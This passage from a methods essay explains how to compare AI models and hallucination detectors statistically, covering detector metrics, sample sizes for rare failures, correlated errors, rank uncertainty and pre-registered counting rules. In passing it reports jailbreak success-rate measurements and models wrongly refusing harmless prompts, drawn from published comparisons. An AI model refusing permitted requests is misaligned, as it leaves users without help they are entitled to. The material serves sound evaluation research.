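Dividing AUPRC by prevalence is meant to correct the order of the scores, but it reverses that order in the endoscopy results. ReXTrust, a detector trained on the models' internal activations, has a higher AUPRC on MedGemma (97.2) than on Lingshu (88.9). After the division, it scores 1.3 on MedGemma and 2.0 on Lingshu. Its AUROC is nearly the same on both.

### Benchmarks for summaries and other sourced text

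Most detectors of unsupported claims produce a score, but an evaluator needs verdicts to calculate balanced accuracy. *MiniCheck* uses a threshold to convert scores into verdicts, following earlier work on summarization, including the papers behind the SummaC and AggreFact benchmarks. Its default threshold is 0.5 for every detector and dataset.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the quality of the scores. Suppose a detector scores every supported claim higher than every unsupported one, but all its scores are above 0.5. Its AUROC is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts every claim and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Tuning the threshold on labelled examples from the same dataset raises the balanced accuracy to 100%. Results from tuning a threshold for each dataset therefore show how well a detector can work for users who have labels from their own documents, while users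 without labels need results from a fixed threshold.

LLM-AggreFact ranks detectors by balanced accuracy, averaged over its datasets. This stops a detector from scoring well by accepting everything, but it can hide large differences between detectors. Godbole and Jia compared two of the leaders, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which averaged 76.2% and 77.4%. In five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either detector were flagged by both.

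On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke had the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke did nearly the reverse. Their ranking on F1 would depend on which class the evaluator calls positive. Suppose that a fifth of the claims are unsupported and that Bespoke's rates are exactly the reverse of GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo then leads by 0.76 to 0.66 if supported claims are the positive class, but both score 0.38 if unsupported claims are.

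Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also rate the same models very differently. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the models' room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while another detector, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia applied an any-error rule to whole summaries, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. They found that tuning the threshold on labelled examples consistently reduced such errors.

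On the datasets with at least six models, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of models and Bespoke misjudged 20%. All of these mistakes were about whether a difference was statistically significant. Neither detector reported a significant lead for a model that was significantly worse according to human judgments.

Two measures rank the same detectors differently on FaithBench, the set of summaries on which detectors often disagree. Bao and colleagues published the balanced accuracy and macro-F1 of 12 detectors, counting a summary as a failure if its worst label was unwanted or questionable. These are six of the detectors, with their ranks among all 12.

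| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% (1st) | 43.6% (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% (2nd) | 40.8% (7th) |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7% (3rd) | 40.9% (6th) |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 55.0% (4th) | 53.4% (2nd) |
| MiniCheck-DeBERTa | 55.0% (5th) | 54.9% (1st) |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | 50.5% (10th) | 49.5% (3rd) |

Across all 12 detectors, 24 of the 66 pairs change order, apparently because some detectors flag summaries more readily than others. About two thirds of the summaries were failures, and we can use that share and a detector's two published scores to estimate its error rates. GPT-4 Turbo must have caught only about a fifth of the failures and wrongly flagged about 5% of the acceptable summaries. MiniCheck-DeBERTa must have caught 70–80% of the failures and wrongly flagged 60–70% of the acceptable summaries.

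The second pattern scores higher on macro-F1 here because failures are so common. If both detectors kept these error rates on a set where 5% of the summaries were failures, GPT-4 Turbo would lead on macro-F1 by about 0.57 to 0.34. The error rates would surely change on easier summaries, but the calculation shows that the MiniCheck models' lead on macro-F1 depends on a share of failures that few users will encounter.

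The comparison also puts some detectors at a disadvantage, because Bao and colleagues chose the passages using disagreements among five of the 12, including GPT-4o. When detectors disagree about a summary, some must be wrong, so this selection lowered the five detectors' scores. The MiniCheck models were not among the five. None of the 12 was reliable on these summaries, with balanced accuracies all between 45% and 58%.

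### When people must review the flags

Precision on a golden set says little about the work a detector will create unless the golden set has the same prevalence as real use. An evaluator can convert it using the detector's two error rates:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a company uses one of Collot and colleagues' two judges to monitor 100,000 replies a day, 100 of which are real failures, and employees check every reply it flags.

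| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 14,565 | 7,574 |
| Real failures among them | 76 | 57 |
| Flags checked per failure found | 192 | 134 |

If the employees can check only about 7,600 flags a day, judge B is better, because they would find 57 failures with B but only about 40 by checking a random half of A's flags. If they can check every flag, they would find 19 more failures with A but have to make about 7,000 more checks, or roughly 360 for each extra failure. The extra checks may be worthwhile if the failures are instructions for making a weapon, but not if they are rude remarks. Balanced accuracy can't show which judge is the better choice, because it gives equal weight to the share of failures caught and the share of acceptable outputs passed, regardless of how serious each kind of mistake is.

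If a company limits the share of flags that can be wrong, it can compare detectors under that limit. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues that neither AUROC nor AUPRC fits this case. AUROC places no limit on that share, while AUPRC measures it at a given sensitivity. The paper instead sets the limit first and then looks for the highest sensitivity within it.

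In the endoscopy study, Lawal and colleagues put sensitivity first, because a doctor loses little by checking a correct answer and a missed error could harm a patient. That is easy to justify when 44–77% of answers contain an error, since even random flags would be right that often. With one failure in 1,000 replies, random flags would be right 0.1% of the time, and judge A's flags only 0.5%. A hospital using such a judge would have to decide whether its doctors would still read the warnings carefully when nearly 200 were false for every correct one.

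## How much data does it take to trust an order?

The hospital example assumed a known rate of one failure in 1,000 replies. Measuring a rate that low is hard, because a test of ordinary size may contain no failures at all. Suppose a model never fails in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

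because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that fails on one request in 100 would therefore still get through the test without a failure about one time in 20. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n.

Kaur applies the rule to public safety tests. A model that fails on none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.57%. Two models with true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would both get a perfect score about one time in five.

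### Telling 0.1% from 0.2%

To distinguish two failure rates p₁ and p₂, an evaluator needs about this many independent trials per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between two equally safe models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, n is about 23,500.

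The worse model would fail about 47 times in such a test and the better one about 24 times. An evaluator needs roughly this many failures whenever failures are rare and one model fails twice as often as the other, so failures that are ten times rarer require ten times as many trials. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, Kaur calculates that each model needs 4,670 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. Lowering the severity threshold produces more failures to count, but the evaluator is then comparing a different quantity.

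### Claims from the same answer

These formulas assume independent trials, but failures tend to cluster among claims in one answer or attempts on one request. If each group has m units, and r is the correlation between two units in the same group, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

When units come in groups of m, with correlation r between units in the same group, each unit contributes its own variance plus r times that variance for each of the m − 1 others in its group. The total variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the units were independent. Dividing the number of units by this factor, called the design effect, gives the equivalent number of independent units.

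The model described earlier made false claims 2% of the time on familiar questions and 42% of the time on obscure ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between claims in the same answer. The table shows how many independent claims would give as much information as 1,000 answers with ten claims each.

| How errors fall | r | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
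| At random | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Mostly on obscure questions | 0.28 | 3.6 | 2,800 |
| All claims in an answer true, or all false | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the model in the middle row made 100 claims per answer instead of ten, the evaluator would have 100,000 claims, worth about 3,400 independent ones. Checking ten times as many claims would add only about 22% more information. Anthropic's computer-use comparison of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 has the same limitation because its 2,800 attempts per model cover only 14 scenarios.

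*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on maths problems written from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates varied from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. For SWE-bench tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects were still only about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

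A standard error estimates how far chance typically moves a result, and a 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each group, and calculates

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) ÷ number of units

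When the units in a group fail together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

This correction needs many groups, because two or three are too few to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu also tried a similar approach, resampling whole groups. The supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time when the groups were ten templates, and only 53% of the time when they were two software projects. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark worked much better.

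A grouped result is also hard to interpret if its numerator and denominator count different units. Kaur cites Anthropic's card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, so the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 4 to 20 in 1,640.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

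When two models answer the same prompts, some of the luck in choosing those prompts affects both and cancels out. The variance of the gap is

variance of A's rate + variance of B's rate − 2 × their covariance

If both rates have the same variance and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by prompt halves the variance of the gap. (Miller puts the saving at a third in an example with these values, but his own formula gives a half.)

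With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gap between two models' failure rates depends only on the prompts where one passes and the other fails. Suppose one model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the other fails on those same prompts plus another 0.1%. An evaluator could distinguish them with about 7,800 shared prompts, instead of 23,500 separate prompts for each model. If the two models never fail on the same prompt, sharing prompts barely reduces the number needed per model.

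### Small safety benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on a normal approximation, which works when there are many independent observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When a model passes or fails every question, the interval has zero width, even though the true score is still uncertain.

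Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for percentages. For no failures in 300 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.3%, slightly wider than the rule of three suggests because it allows for error in both directions. Their title warns against using the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred" data points, but rare failures can require far more. Even with no failures in 10,000 trials, the approximation gives an interval of zero width.

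Safety researchers often use small prompt sets. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual jailbreak sets have 100 to 500 prompts, and that some researchers use as few as 40 of those prompts. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

They re-examined an OpenAI paper reporting that its o1 model resisted harmful requests better than existing models and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. They estimated from a chart that o1 handled 232 of 250 harmless prompts correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 222. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, they calculated that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 12% of the time.

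The models answered the same prompts, however, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts both wrongly refused. If Claude wrongly refused every prompt that o1 did, the models differed on only ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and chance would produce such a lopsided split only 0.2% of the time. If they never wrongly refused the same prompt, chance would produce a gap this large about 18% of the time. Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because larger internal tests support it.

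o1's lead on harmful requests was highly significant according to an automatic judge but not according to human labels, which put the models at 92% and 90%. More prompts would not have corrected the judge's errors, and they would not remove differences in how researchers set up an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable settings, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

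They also give two reasons for using small test sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, and a large effect is visible after only a few requests. If an attack works on all 50 requests in a test, the rule of three implies a true success rate above about 94%.

### Three summaries in FaithBench

By contrast, the gap at the top of FaithBench is small. In Bao and colleagues' preprint, 24 of GPT-4o's 61 summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, against 27 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is better, even under the assumption most favourable to that ranking, which is that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on every passage GPT-4o did and on three more. If two equally good models differed on only three passages, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time.

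If the true rates matched the observed ones, an unpaired test would need about 1,600 passages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GPT-4o and last-place Command R differ by 21 summaries, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

Bootstrapping can show how much the whole order depends on which passages happened to be in the test:

1. Draw 61 passages at random from the original 61, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
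2. For each passage drawn, keep the verdicts on all ten models' summaries together.
3. Recalculate the failure rates and rank the models.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the share of resamples in which each model comes first, dividing ties equally.

Drawing whole passages keeps the models paired and related errors together. Drawing each model's summaries separately would lose the pairing, and drawing single claims would separate related errors, making the order look too certain.

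The published totals are enough to estimate how often the top two models would keep their order, under different assumptions about whether they failed on the same passages. If they failed on unrelated passages, GPT-4o would have fewer failures in about 68% of resamples and GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 26%, with ties in the rest. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, GPT-4o would lead in about 95% and never trail. That 95% is not the probability that GPT-4o is better, because the resamples can only reuse the three passages on which the models would then differ. All three favour GPT-4o, which is quite likely to happen by chance.

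*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found the same weakness in simulations. Bootstrapped intervals contained a model's true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini's alternative method compares every pair of models and corrects for the number of tests. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. These intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time even with ties.

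The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as one unit of the sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on MMLU, with 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted each wording of each question as a unit, they could clearly tell the models apart. When they counted each subject as a unit, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis applies only to those questions, while the second also allows for new subjects. By the same reasoning, AILuminate's 12,000 prompts provide only 12 units for predicting how models would rank on a new kind of hazard.

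### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Some researchers try to avoid huge samples by measuring how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful response, even if none did. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries on a transformed scale and extended it to predict the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

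The method assumes that the small set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include no dangerous ones, and testing on the rest may reveal little about how a model would respond to one.

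Related prompts can also make a forecast look better than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a random 30% of 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If the split was by paraphrase, almost every request had versions in both the 30% and the remainder, so the test is weak evidence of how well the forecasts work for new requests. Qiu recommends keeping all variants from one source together when splitting the data.

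*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long response, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the probability of a very long response is 1%, though neither step is rare. The paper estimates the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. Its prompts are artificial, and it doesn't present the results as rates in real use.

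These methods can warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release. But a forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is much less useful for choosing between two models when one is twice as risky as the other.

### Choosing the rule in advance

Even with enough data, an evaluator can produce a false lead by trying several counting rules and publishing the most favourable. Four possible units, three severity thresholds, two ways to treat declined questions and two judges make 48 rules. If a developer's model is exactly as safe as a competitor's, it has a 2.5% chance of a statistically significant lead under one fixed rule. With 20 independent rules, it has a 40% chance of such a lead under at least one. Rules applied to the same outputs usually agree to some extent, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 2.5% unless they always agreed.

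The developer could report all 20 results and apply a stricter standard to each. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false finding by 20. Telling a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% one would then take about 45,000 trials per model instead of 23,500. Choosing one rule before seeing the results avoids the need for these extra trials. A developer who doesn't yet know which rule to use can choose it with part of the data and compare the models on the rest.

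Kaur recommends publishing in advance the harm categories, the smallest rates the test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents, follows much of this advice. It pre-registers its hypotheses and analysis plan, compares agents on the same simulated faults, and uses the rule of three to set the number of runs.

Choosing the counting rule in advance prevents a developer from fitting it to the results, but the rule may still be a poor one. A developer who knows that its model writes short answers can choose to count faulty answers instead of false claims, and gain an advantage without looking at any new data. Readers can check for this only if the developer also publishes the results under the other rules, or the verdicts needed to calculate them.
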